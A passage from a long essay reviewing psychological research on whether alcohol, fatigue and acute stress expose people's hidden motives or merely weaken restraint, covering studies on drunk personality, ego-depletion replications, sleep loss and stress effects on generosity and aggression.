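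The questionnaire is a bigger problem. A man who resents his friends and hides it will probably hide it when he describes himself on paper, and his friends can't report what they don't know. If drink then exposed his resentment, a stranger who correctly noticed it would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the questionnaire. The result is therefore good evidence that a moderate amount of alcohol doesn't make people's acknowledged traits easier to see, but much weaker evidence about traits they conceal.

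### Changes that drinkers feel and observers miss

The effect of alcohol may also depend on the company. The psychologist Kasey Creswell told Carnegie Mellon University that people drinking with friends will probably have a good time with or without alcohol, but that alcohol has a strong effect when they are with strangers they want to impress. Rachel Winograd and her colleagues studied groups of friends in *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality Using Self and Observer Reports*, the 156-person experiment in which participants and trained raters disagreed.

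The participants were in 43 groups of three or four. Half the groups drank vodka and Sprite, mixed to bring each person to a blood alcohol level of about 0.09 percent, and the other half drank plain Sprite. All the groups then worked through discussion questions and logic puzzles on camera. An average of about seven raters judged each participant from the recordings.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personality May Change When You Drink, But Less Than You Think*, drinkers reported changes in all five major personality traits. They described themselves as more extraverted and emotionally stable, and as less conscientious, agreeable and open to experience. Raters reliably saw a difference only in extraversion, with drinkers seeming more gregarious, assertive and active.

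Agreeableness is the trait most relevant to whether someone insults a friend, and the drinkers' own reports of it were inconsistent. In the dissertation version of *An Experimental Investigation of Drunk Personality*, participants described their typical drunk selves as less agreeable two weeks before the laboratory session, but their self-ratings in the laboratory showed no reliable drop. The earlier descriptions may have reflected memories of worse evenings or common beliefs about drink.

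Winograd said in UMSL's *Investigating drunk personality* (2017) that the participants and the raters were both partly right, because the raters reported what they could see and the drinkers felt real changes that nobody else could perceive. If so, the drinkers were hard to read, since several trained raters with a recording missed most of the changes they felt. But nobody drank a placebo, so the drinkers may instead have reported changes because they expected alcohol to cause them.

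The comparison could also miss evidence for the revelation view. Winograd's raters looked for average differences between drinkers and sober people, but the view doesn't predict that everyone will change in the same direction. If alcohol brought out kindness in half the drinkers and cruelty in the other half, their average agreeableness might not change at all. Orehek's measure of accuracy avoids this problem because it tracks differences between individuals.

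People seem to differ in how drink changes them. In *Searching for Mr. Hyde* (2015), Winograd, Douglas Steinley and Kenneth Sher sorted student drinkers into four types by comparing their sober and drunken personalities. The type that changed most, which they called Nutty Professors, did not suffer greater harm from drinking, according to *The Psychologist*. The kind of change mattered more than its size, and someone who seems very different after a few drinks may only have become more talkative.

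Neither experiment gave people much reason to be nasty. A logic puzzle among friends seldom brings up old grievances, and Winograd thought that raters might have seen something very different at bars and parties, where people could be much drunker. Orehek and colleagues warned that heavier drinking could lead others to see people less positively and less accurately.

### Promises that don't survive sobriety

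When people drink, they also vow to change jobs, call a former partner or finally learn the guitar. If drink reveals what they really want, these vows should predict their later behavior better than the cautious things they say when sober.

Sevincer and Oettingen (2009), in *Alcohol Breeds Empty Goal Commitments*, tested this with students in Germany. In the first of two studies, 60 students named the relationship goal most on their minds, such as starting to date someone they had recently met, and rated how likely they were to achieve it. They then drank either vodka and tonic or a placebo, and said how disappointed they would be if they failed, which served as the measure of commitment. Students who drank the placebo were more committed to goals they thought they could reach. Among those who drank alcohol, expected success made no detectable difference to commitment, so students with poor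 prospects were more committed than similar students in the placebo group.

The second study, with 63 students, added two questions about commitment. It also added a follow-up three weeks later, when the researchers asked the students to list everything they had done toward the goal since the experiment. For each link, the table shows how many standard deviations the second measure rose, on average, when the first was one standard deviation higher.

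| Link | Alcohol | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation before drinking → commitment after drinking | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.77 |
| Commitment after drinking → actions over three weeks | −0.20 (not significant) | 0.58 |
| Expectation before drinking → actions over three weeks | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The drinkers' sober estimates of their chances were a better guide to what they would do than their commitment after vodka. The second row covers only 29 drinkers, so the true link could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2. Even the top of that range is far below the placebo group's 0.58. Alcohol did not make the students more optimistic, since they rated their chances about the same before and after drinking. They apparently just gave those chances less weight.

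A believer in *in vino veritas* could reasonably answer that a student who says after two drinks that she would be heartbroken never to go out with someone may be right about how much she wants to. She may do nothing about it later only because she still thinks she has no chance. On this reading, her wish was real, and alcohol let her state it without considering her chances. One could test this by checking whether drinkers' commitment to a goal matched how important they had said it was when sober.

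But what drinkers say about their commitment also depends on how the question is worded. In *Alcohol Affects Goal Commitment by Explicitly and Implicitly Induced Myopia*, Sevincer, Oettingen and Lerner (2012) ran two further experiments, each with 108 students who named a goal that was important to them but unlikely, such as becoming a professional soccer player. In the first, some students answered ordinary questions about their commitment, while others answered the same questions with a bold clause reminding them that they thought the goal unlikely. With the reminder, drinkers reported less commitment than the placebo group, averaging 3.2 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Without the reminder, the groups did not differ significantly.

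In the second experiment, a computer flashed the words "unattainable" and "unrealizable" too briefly for students to notice them. Drinkers who received these prompts were again less committed than the placebo group (3.6 against 4.6). Studies of unnoticed prompts have often failed to replicate, so the result with bold type is more believable, even though the effect was statistically weaker.

This is what one would expect if alcohol narrows attention. Drinkers seem to commit to a goal when thinking about the prize and to lose heart when thinking about the odds. One result fits this explanation less well. Without a reminder, drinkers in the later experiments should have been more committed than the placebo group, as drinkers with poor prospects had been in 2009, but they weren't. Sevincer and colleagues point out that the later instructions asked for an unlikely goal, so everyone was thinking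 about the odds from the start. Their explanation is plausible, but it needs its own test.

Suppose the polite colleague announces after his insult that he is finished with his friend. Treating this like a drunken plan to play professional soccer is an extrapolation, because none of these students vowed to end a friendship. Still, the friend would be sensible to wait and see whether the colleague avoids him over the next three weeks.

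### A direct test of hidden motives

To test whether drink exposes what people hide, researchers could ask people privately, weeks in advance, whether they resented a particular friend, and recruit equal numbers who did and didn't. Each participant would spend an evening with the friend after having alcohol, a placebo or an openly nonalcoholic drink. They would have a good reason to stay pleasant, such as a prize they could only win together. Judges who didn't know what the participants had drunk or which of them held grudges would watch recordings of the evenings and guess who was resentful.

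The revelation view predicts that the judges would identify more of the resentful people when those they judged had been drinking, without wrongly accusing many more of the others. The judges could catch more grudges but also make so many more false accusations that each accusation became weaker evidence of a grudge. A drunken insult can likewise be weaker evidence of a grudge than a sober one.

The closest existing experiment tested whether alcohol makes people reveal secrets, rather than grudges. Mindthoff, Hagsand and Compo (2019), in *Does alcohol loosen the tongue?*, gave 116 people alcohol, a placebo or a sober control drink, then asked them to disclose a transgression, either their own or someone else's. People were more likely to report their own wrongdoing than another person's, but alcohol did not significantly affect whether they reported a transgression.

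This is fairly weak evidence against the popular idea that a couple of drinks will get a secret out of someone, because each drink went to only about 39 people. If half the sober participants disclosed something, the margin of error on the difference between two drink groups would be about 22 percentage points, so alcohol could have led quite a few more people to disclose something without the researchers detecting it. Also, a participant who reported nothing may have been guarding a secret or may not have had one.

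Participants in *Does Alcohol Loosen the Tongue?* were also only mildly to moderately drunk, and *Eyewitness testimony* (Research Outreach, 2021), an article about Hagsand's research, notes that higher levels of intoxication still need testing. But when people are that drunk, their listeners have often been drinking too. *A moderate dose of alcohol selectively reduces empathic accuracy* (Thiel, Ostafin and colleagues, 2018) studied 54 men and found that even a moderate dose made them worse, in some respects, at working out what another person was thinking and feeling.

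Alcohol also impairs memory. Research Outreach describes field experiments in bars in which witnesses with a breath alcohol level above about 0.10 percent recalled fewer details of what they had seen, and recalled them less accurately. If the friend also had six drinks, he should check with someone who was sober what the colleague said.

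## Whether self-control wears out with use

The colleague might instead insult his friend while sober, at the end of a fourteen-hour day. People would say he had run out of patience, as if patience were a supply. For about two decades, many psychologists thought self-control worked roughly like that.

### A limited supply

The theory began with a pattern in older research. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister recalls reading that navy crews could not keep watching their sonar screens closely, even though they might die if they missed a submarine. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. He suspected that all such efforts use the same energy, and that self-control fails when that energy runs low.

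In *Ego depletion*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) tested whether self-control wears out with use by giving people two unrelated tasks in a row. In the best-known experiment, people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolates later gave up on unsolvable puzzles sooner than people who had not had to resist anything. In other experiments, people did worse at anagrams after suppressing their emotions and became more passive after a task that required a lot of self-control.

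This *two-task design* became standard. One group does a task that requires self-control, another does an easier version, and both then do the same second task. If the first group does worse on the second task, the difference is the depletion effect. The second task has to differ from the first, because otherwise people might do worse merely from boredom.

Some supporters later identified the supply with glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain, so a sweet drink should restore self-control. By 2016, according to Neuroskeptic, in *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, researchers had found signs of bias in the published experiments on whether it does. There is also a simpler difficulty. Baumeister reports that depleted people perform well again if someone offers them a good incentive, though they are even more depleted afterward. Money contains no sugar, so these people can't have run out of fuel.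 Baumeister and Vohs (2016) therefore suggest that people start saving energy long before it is gone, much as tired muscles can still manage one more sprint. (A language model, whose weights stay fixed, has no comparable supply to save late in a long conversation.)

### Unable or unwilling

Inzlicht and Schmeichel (2012), in *What is ego depletion?*, offered the main rival explanation, which does not require self-control to use up a limited resource. They proposed that after working hard at something they had to do, people care less about further effort and more about rest and enjoyment, and their attention shifts accordingly. On this account, a tired dieter is still able to refuse cake but is less motivated to do so.

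Suppose again that the colleague has an impulse to insult of 6 and restraint of 8. The original theory predicted that if a long day drained his restraint to 4, he would insult his friend no matter who was listening. According to the rival theory, the day only makes politeness seem less worth the trouble, so he will recover his manners when his boss walks in. The revised theory now predicts this too, since a person who is only saving energy can use it when the stakes rise, and so it has become hard to tell apart from the rival.

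One experiment counts against the idea that self-control draws on a supply that drains with use. *When More Depletion Offsets the Ego Depletion Effect* reports that Chinese participants did worse after one self-control task, as usual, but not after several, when a supply should have been even lower. This is only one experiment, however, and depletion experiments from that period have a poor replication record.

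The rival theory also counts more strongly against the revelation view, because if it is right, tiredness changes what people want. The colleague may be rude at ten in the evening because he badly wants the conversation to end, a wish he didn't have at breakfast.

### The large replications

An early meta-analysis of 198 tests estimated the depletion effect at *d* = 0.62. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that other researchers then reanalyzed the same data, allowing for the likelihood that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The corrected effect was not meaningfully different from zero.

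In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016), 23 laboratories ran the same preregistered experiment on a total of 2,141 people. Participants first did a computer task involving the letter "e", with more complicated rules for the depletion group. They then responded to sets of three digits in which the value and position of the target digit either agreed, as in 121, or conflicted, as in 112 (Medical Xpress, 2016). All but one of the laboratories had predicted at least a small effect. The combined result was *d* = 0.04 (range −0.07 to 0.15), compared with 0.69 in the original 2014 experiment. Two laboratories found a significant depletion effect and one found a significant effect in the opposite direction, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result among 23.

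Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs replied that the task was a poor one. They wrote that Baumeister had suggested several well-established procedures, but the project would accept only computerized tasks that did not depend on language or culture. Under pressure to find one, he passed along the 2014 experiment, which he did not regard as a definitive test. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, made a more specific objection. In Baumeister's original version of the letter task, people first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to override the habit. The replication left out the habit-forming step, so its task may have required little self-control.

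That criticism is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing before the results came in. Baumeister and Vohs also promised a better test, and Vohs later led one. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) asked experts on depletion to propose suitable tasks for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, and 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people using one of two procedures.

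- In 20 laboratories, everyone spent seven minutes crossing out every "e" on a page. On a second page, the depletion group had to follow new rules for up to eight minutes, crossing out an "e" only if it was in the right position relative to other vowels. Everyone then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen, and two of the three figures were impossible.
- In the other 16, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip. The depletion group could not use any word containing an "a" or an "n". Everyone then made estimates, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

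The first procedure restored the habit that Dang had missed, but the overall effect was still *d* = 0.06 (range −0.02 to 0.14). The results were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.3. The clearest sign of depletion was that the depletion group gave up on the figures about 27 seconds sooner, after an average of more than 16 minutes.

Under their preregistered rules, the researchers had excluded 30 percent of the participants, mostly for making too many errors on the letter task, not being native speakers or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny (*d* = 0.08). Baumeister complains that a journal editor made the team emphasize the nonsignificant result and move the significant one to a supplementary file. The details of the significant result are in the supplement, but the abstract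 reports it too, and the team had committed in advance to the analysis with exclusions. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the experiment does not settle whether the effect exists.

Baumeister argues more broadly that most failed replications did not deplete their participants, so they did not test the theory. He cites a reanalysis by Dang that found an effect in the 2016 data among participants who had been depleted. Vohs and colleagues likewise found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. But people who find a task exhausting may differ in other ways from people who don't, so this comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. In the 2021 experiment, participants rated their fatigue after the second task, when those who had just given up early had a reason to say they were tired.

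The defense also risks making the theory impossible to disprove, if a failed experiment counts as evidence that nobody was depleted. The writing task is a good check on the defense, because participants found the version without "a" and "n" much harder than the ordinary one (*d* = 3.09). It made no detectable difference to their estimates afterward (*d* = 0.01), so five minutes of great difficulty doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect.

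Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021) had slightly more success in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*. Twelve laboratories gave 1,775 people the Stroop task, which typically involves naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color. They then tested whether participants could avoid looking at a distraction. The effect was significant but small (*d* = 0.10), rising to 0.16 without participants who might have been answering at random.

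### Forty minutes of effort

In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made the first task much longer. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding antisaccade task, in which they had to look at the opposite side of the screen from a flash. They then did a Go/No-Go task, pressing a key for most signals and holding back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, tested in laboratories and online, the depletion effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with no sign that it varied between samples.

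That is about half the old estimate and several times the effects in the other replications. A random person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the comparison group about 59 times in 100, compared with 52 times in 100 for the overall effect that Vohs and colleagues found. A task's length seems to matter more than its difficulty. Five minutes of hard writing had an effect of 0.01, up to eight minutes of awkward letter-crossing had an effect of 0.12, and more than half an hour of looking away from flashes had an effect above 0.3. This pattern is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in other ways and the gap between the two shorter ones could easily be chance.

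Baumeister responded that the matter should now be settled. He considers ego depletion perhaps the best-replicated finding in social psychology and invites anyone who disagrees to name a better one. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, also finds the new result convincing, but thinks Dang and colleagues found ordinary tiredness. The original theory described a special resource that a few minutes of resisting cookies could use up. Research on fatigue had long found that effects usually take hours to appear, and according to its leading theories, tired people become less willing to make an effort but remain able to.

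Baumeister and Inzlicht disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since Baumeister now calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue". They differ on what to do with the more than 1,000 earlier studies. Inzlicht still considers most of them worthless because they used short tasks, and he thinks researchers have to test each claim again with about 320 people per experiment, or about 3,100 for an effect size of 0.10. Baumeister answers that hundreds of published findings support the theory and almost none show people doing better when depleted, whereas chance would have produced equal numbers of both.

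That would be a good argument if researchers published everything they found, but a researcher who expects depletion and finds the opposite is likely to assume that something went wrong and leave the result unpublished. In the 2016 project, where every laboratory's result was published regardless of its direction, the results were two to one in favor of depletion. The new experiment is good evidence that long mental effort makes people somewhat worse at holding back a response, but it adds little support for the claims about radishes and chocolate.

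### Errors on a keyboard

Holding back a key press is a form of restraint, so these results support the claim that tiredness weakens restraint. They can't show that tiredness exposes a motive, because participants learned to press the key during the experiment and had no hidden wish to press it at the wrong moment. The unsolvable figures can't show this either, because someone who gives up on them 27 seconds early may have noticed that they can't be solved.

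Fatigue may also change how people answer without reducing their ability. *Strong effort manipulations reduce response caution* (Inzlicht, 2019) found in a preregistered experiment that hard effort made people respond less cautiously. A less cautious person settles for the first answer that seems good enough. If the colleague does this in conversation, he may say something hurtful without checking how it would sound, and he would also be more likely to blurt out a compliment.

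Hofmann and colleagues measured a motive, people's liking for candy, before a depletion task and found that it guided their eating afterward. But the study dates from the years when experiments used short depletion tasks, so this is one of the findings that need retesting.

Evidence from outside the laboratory has a similar limit. Inzlicht and Baumeister both point out that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on, and that hospital staff clean their hands less often toward the end of a long shift. These lapses can harm patients, but they probably don't reveal a hidden dislike of hygiene. Washing one's hands for the fortieth time takes effort, and so does explaining to a disappointed patient why antibiotics won't help.

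### Cheating and fighting

Honesty is a better subject, because people can gain by cheating and often have to resist it. In 2009, Nicole Mead and her colleagues reported that people who had just used self-control overstated their test scores for money more than others did. Vohs and colleagues cite that study as an earlier use of the tasks in their own experiment, which found little effect of depletion. The cheating result remains weak evidence that tired people are dishonest until someone repeats the experiment with a much longer first task.

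Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, used long tasks. For about 45 minutes, one group suppressed their emotions, gave deliberately false answers and did the Stroop task, while a comparison group did similar tasks that required no self-control. Everyone then played each of a set of anonymous games once, for real money.

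In the Hawk and Dove game, two players compete for something valuable. A dove settles peacefully, while a hawk tries to seize everything, which works well against a dove but harms both players if both are hawks. In the first study, with 44 people, 86 percent of the comparison group chose the peaceful option, but only 41 percent of the fatigued group did. With about 22 people in each group, the true gap could be roughly 20 to 70 percentage points. A second study, with 403 people, again found significantly more aggressive choices after the tiring tasks.

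This is the best evidence that fatigue makes people nastier, but other results from the same participants count against the idea that it exposes a selfishness they normally control. They also played the Dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another, who has no say. A selfish player loses nothing by keeping everything, so conscience is the main thing stopping him. If fatigue had released a hidden selfishness, people should have given less, but in both studies the fatigued group shared about as much as the comparison group. Their contributions to a common fund, in a separate game, didn't fall detectably either.

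In that game, players could also punish one another. Fatigue did not change how much they punished, but it led fewer people to punish players who had contributed too little and more to punish another player at random. Ordali and colleagues call this spiteful. It might equally be carelessness, since choosing at random takes less thought than working out who deserves a punishment.

Carelessness could explain the first Hawk and Dove result. If tired people had picked without thinking, about half would have chosen peace, and with 22 people, the observed 41 percent could easily differ from half by chance. But people choosing at random should also have behaved differently in the other games, and they didn't. The aggression may therefore be real, but limited to situations where someone else is competing for the same prize.

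It is also unclear whether lost restraint caused the increase in aggression. Ordali and colleagues gave participants a Go/No-Go task before and after the 45 minutes, and the fatigued group did no worse than the other. They suggest that practice made up for tiredness. That may be true, but it leaves the experiment without behavioral evidence that restraint had weakened when people became more aggressive. The fatigued group also didn't report feeling more tired or being in a worse mood. The researchers found more slow, sleep-like activity toward the front of the brain, in areas involved in self-control, and people with a larger increase were somewhat more likely to play aggressively (*p* = 0.04). They acknowledge that this doesn't establish whether the brain activity affected anyone's decisions.

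### After a bad night

Losing sleep causes the kind of tiredness people know best, but it affects much more than self-control. Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, asked 24 young adults how willing they would be to help in everyday situations, such as when a stranger is struggling with grocery bags. The participants answered once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average willingness to help fell from 3.88 to 3.59 without sleep, and it fell in 78 percent of them. It made no significant difference whether the person in need was a stranger or someone they knew.

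Participants said what they would do, and they knew they had stayed up all night, so some may have answered as they thought a sleepless person should. According to the script view, a bad night gives people an excuse, much as a few drinks do.

The same participants could earn a dollar a minute, for up to eight minutes, by pressing a key rapidly. They kept going for an average of 5.8 minutes after a normal night and 4.0 minutes after a sleepless one. Reluctance to make an effort explains this drop better than selfishness, which can't account for it because the money was theirs. But reluctance doesn't fully explain why they were less willing to help after a sleepless night, since that difference remained after the researchers adjusted for effort and mood.

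In a second study, 136 people kept diaries for four days. They were less willing to help after nights when they spent a larger share of their time in bed awake. The number of hours they slept made no clear difference.

The third study examined more than three million donations on an American website between 2001 and 2016. Donations were about 10 percent smaller in the week after the clocks went forward in spring, when many people lose up to an hour of sleep. Giving a smaller amount saves money but hardly any effort, so this result is harder to explain by passivity and is the strongest evidence of the three that tired people are selfish. There was no such drop in Arizona and Hawaii, which don't change their clocks, but the estimate for those two states is so imprecise that their difference from the rest of the country could be due to chance.

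Other research on sleep suggests passivity more than greed. In studies described in *The new science of sleep*, losing an hour of sleep made people less likely to vote, sign petitions and volunteer. People who don't vote gain little except the effort they save. Ben Simon and Walker (2018), in *Sleep loss causes social withdrawal and loneliness*, found that sleepless people also withdrew from others. Passivity was one of the effects that Baumeister and colleagues reported in 1998.

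So tired people are often careless, and they tend to avoid effort, even when it would benefit them. There is less evidence that they become selfish, and the clearest sign of hostility comes from a single game. If the colleague gets off a night flight and forgets to ask about his friend's sick mother, or answers a question with a grunt, the friend can explain it by tiredness alone. Tiredness isn't enough to explain why he would spend an hour at midnight writing an abusive email, because tired people tend to avoid that much effort.

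## What acute stress does to generosity and aggression in the laboratory

Plato's Athenian imagined a potion that would test courage by causing fear. Psychologists now have something similar in laboratory methods for inducing stress, though they have used them more to test generosity. The best-known method is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges.

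Zhen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Acute psychosocial stress increases third-party helping but not punishing behavior*, used a typical version of the stress procedure with 65 students. Those in the stress group had five minutes to prepare a speech defending themselves against an accusation of shoplifting. They then spoke for five minutes on camera, in front of two people in white coats who kept a neutral expression, and had to keep going even if they ran out of things to say. Next, they counted down from 1,022 in steps of 13, starting again after every mistake. The comparison group summarized a travel article, read the summary aloud in an empty room and did easy sums on paper.

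The test takes a lot of staff, as Giles, Mahoney and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response*. Some researchers instead have people hold a hand in ice-cold water or do arithmetic on a computer. Others warn participants that an electric shock may come at any moment.

To check that the procedure worked, researchers measure people's heart rate and the level of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva. *Acute stressors and cortisol responses* (2004), a review of 208 laboratory studies, found that demanding tasks raise cortisol if people can't control the outcome or if others might judge them badly. Participants also rate how stressed they feel, but these ratings often don't match the physical measures, so someone whose heart is racing can report feeling fine.

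### Two theories of what threat does

In 1932 the physiologist Walter Cannon described the *fight-or-flight* response, in which a threatened person either attacks or escapes. According to *Tend and Befriend Theory* (2011), researchers now also count social withdrawal and drinking as forms of flight. In 2000 the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues proposed a different response, *tend and befriend*, in which people under threat protect their children and look for allies. They thought this response was more typical of women.

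The first theory predicts that stress will make people more hostile or selfish, and the second that it will make them kinder. Neither fits the revelation view well, because in both the threat creates a new motive. A man who shares his money because a threat makes him want allies has not revealed a generosity he normally hides. To reveal motives, stress would have to weaken restraint without changing the motives themselves. Its effects should then differ from person to person, with selfish people becoming more selfish and kind people staying at least as kind.

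### Sharing after a bad speech

Von Dawans, Heinrichs and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity*, tested the two theories on 67 male students. They chose men because, under Taylor's theory, men should respond mainly with fight or flight. The men gave a stressful speech, or read quietly if they were in the comparison group, and then played games for real money with anonymous partners who had not been through the stress test. They played again after a round of arithmetic.

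- **Trust:** a player could take 14 units and leave his partner 14, or trust the partner with a larger sum. The partner could then split it, 30 each, or keep 60 and leave him nothing. The men played both roles.
- **Sharing:** a player could keep 30 units or split them equally.
- **Punishment:** a player could accept an unfair offer, such as 2 units out of 50, or reject it so that neither player got anything. Researchers call this *costly punishment*.
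- **Risk:** a player chose between a safer and a riskier lottery.

Stressed men trusted their partners more (*d* = 0.62), repaid trust more often (0.60) and shared more (0.57). Stress had no detectable effect on punishment or on choices in the lotteries, so the stressed men had not simply become reckless. They also did as well as the unstressed men on an attention test right afterward, which makes it less likely that they shared because they weren't thinking clearly. But with about 34 men in each group, the margin of error on each effect is roughly 0.5, so the real effects could be very small or very large.

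Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, stressed participants gave another player an average of 37 tokens, and unstressed participants gave 29, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.047). Zhen and colleagues list other experiments in which stressed people trusted less, gave less to charity or made more selfish decisions. In *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory*, Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021) tested 192 volunteers and found no significant effect on altruism, cooperation or nastiness.

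Reviewers disagree about how to classify some results. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* counts an experiment by Vinkers and colleagues as evidence that stress can make men kinder, while Zhen and colleagues cite it as evidence that stress reduces donations.

### An average close to zero

Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm (2022), in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, combined 23 studies with 77 effects and 2,197 participants. They found no overall difference between stressed and unstressed people in prosocial behavior (behavior that benefits others; standardized mean difference, SMD = −0.06) or in costly punishment (SMD = −0.11). An SMD of −0.06 means that a random stressed person would be more generous than a random unstressed person about 48 times in 100. The type of stressor, the participants' gender and the delay before the game did not explain why studies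 differed. Results depended somewhat on whether the money went to a person or a charity, and on how complicated the decision was. A 2024 meta-analysis by Chrusciel and colleagues does not seem to have settled the matter, since later researchers cite both meta-analyses as showing no consistent effect in either direction.

Average generosity did not fall under stress, as it should have if most people are selfish underneath and pressure strips away their politeness. This result is less of a problem for the view that stress reveals motives that differ from person to person, because stress could make some people kinder and others more selfish without changing the average.

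It is also unclear whether laboratory stress weakens restraint. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, combined studies of whether people prefer a smaller sum now to a larger one later. If stress made people give in to impulses, it should have made them less willing to wait, but the meta-analysis found no such effect. Patience with money is only one kind of restraint, though, so the finding may not apply to others, such as keeping oneself from shouting at a friend.

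### People who were already selfish

The revelation view does better in an experiment on who becomes selfish under stress. For *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues scanned the brains of 46 stressed and 45 unstressed young men as they used a device that measured how hard they squeezed. In each of 150 rounds, a man could rest for one credit or squeeze for at least a second to earn two to ten. In half the rounds, the credits went to the next participant, a stranger supposedly called Thomas.

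When the squeezing was fairly easy, unstressed men were as willing to squeeze for Thomas as for themselves, but stressed men were more willing to squeeze for themselves. When it was hard, men in both groups favored themselves. Stress did not detectably change how hard the men squeezed once they had agreed to, so it seems to have affected their decisions rather than their strength.

The researchers also measured each man's *social value orientation*, his general tendency to divide money selfishly or generously between himself and someone else. Among the more selfish men, the share of effort devoted to Thomas was about three percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of reported stress. Among the more generous men, the share did not vary reliably with stress. If the revelation view is right, a tendency measured separately should show more strongly under stress, as selfishness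 did here. I know of no better evidence for the view in the research on stress.

It still has serious weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned men to the stress test, but they could not randomly assign how stressed each man felt. A comparison of the two assigned groups showed no significant sign that the test affected selfish men differently from generous ones (*p* = 0.37). The pattern did not appear with differences in cortisol either, only with the men's own ratings of their stress, and men who found the session stressful may have differed in other ways. For example, a selfish man who resented being there might have reported more stress and also done less for Thomas.

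Forbes and colleagues reply that stress procedures don't work on some people, especially in a scanner, which can itself stress the comparison group. That reasonably explains why the assigned groups might not differ, but it doesn't restore the benefit of random assignment.

The sample was also small for such a complicated result. One reviewer objected that the researchers had chosen its size for a simpler comparison, and the researchers agreed that the experiment should be repeated with more people. After correction for multiple tests, the main difference between stressed and unstressed men was significant at only one of the five effort levels. Another reviewer suspected that fatigue explained the result. The stressed men did rate the squeezing as more demanding afterward, but the men whose ratings rose most were not the ones who refused to work, so fatigue is a less likely explanation.

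Even if the result holds up, the men had already shown their selfishness when dividing money, so it was not hidden, much as the most aggressive drinkers in the alcohol experiments already had a record of aggression. The men also had little reason to care about Thomas, whom they never met. Narrowed attention could also have made them favor themselves, because their own discomfort in the scanner was far more noticeable than a stranger's earnings, but it would not by itself explain why the generous men resisted.

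Other studies of individual differences conflict. *Empathy Modulates the Effect of Stress Reactivity on Generous Giving* (Azulay, Guy and colleagues, 2022) reports that people with high empathy gave more as their cortisol rose, while people with low empathy gave less. That also looks like stress strengthening an existing tendency. But Scimex's *Altruistic people become more selfish when put under stress* describes nearly the opposite result. People who were good at imagining what others think and feel had given more before the stressful task, but their donations fell as their cortisol rose. Cortisol had no effect on the others' donations. A defender of the revelation view could say that the first group's earlier generosity hid a deeper selfishness, but would have to specify in advance whose generosity hides selfishness.

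### Helping victims and punishing offenders

In most sharing games, people can only be more or less generous. Zhen and colleagues let students choose between selfishness, hostility and kindness. Each student watched what appeared to be a player dividing 100 tokens with a recipient who had no say. The student had 50 tokens and could keep them or spend some. Each token spent would either take three from the player who divided the 100 tokens or give three to the recipient.

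Stressed students gave more to the victims than unstressed students, but they did not punish more. In a second task, the students imagined witnessing a robbery or a traffic accident just as they needed to make an urgent call to avoid a large financial loss. Stressed students tended to choose to call an ambulance first, instead of the police or their own contact. In both tasks, students could easily act selfishly or express anger in a socially acceptable way, and stress did not make them do either more often.

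In *Acute stress during witnessing injustice shifts third-party interventions from punishing the perpetrator*, Wang, Wu and colleagues used cold water to induce stress. Stressed people helped more often and punished less, but only when the division was as unfair as 80 to 20 or 90 to 10. This result came from an exploratory analysis, done after the main test of whether the effect of stress on people's choices varied with the level of unfairness was not significant (*p* = 0.108). The evidence for more helping is better than the evidence for less punishment. Wang and colleagues suggest that helping a victim is the more habitual response, while punishment takes more deliberation.

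Generosity and aggression may depend more on who the other person is than on stress. In a 2026 experiment, Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues gave 121 men and women the speech and arithmetic test (*Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors*). Each participant then played the trust, sharing and punishment games, first with other young adults who had not taken the test and afterward with the judges who had just stressed them.

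| Average number of choices out of 4 | With peers | With the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner | 2.52 | 2.02 |
| Repaid the partner's trust | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| Shared | 2.83 | 2.27 |
| Punished an unfair offer | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The stressed participants were kinder to one group than to the other, as the conditional view would predict. Someone who saw the results for only one group would have formed a different impression of them. They still shared with the judges more than half the time, so their retaliation was mild.

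This experiment can't show that stress caused the difference, because everyone in it was stressed. People might trust an unfriendly stranger in a white coat less than a peer even when they aren't stressed. The participants with the strongest stress response did not show a larger gap between peers and judges. Everyone also played with the peers first, so the order may have mattered. Still, the experiment suggests one reason earlier results conflict. If a stressed person's generosity depends on who receives it, experiments with different recipients will produce different results.

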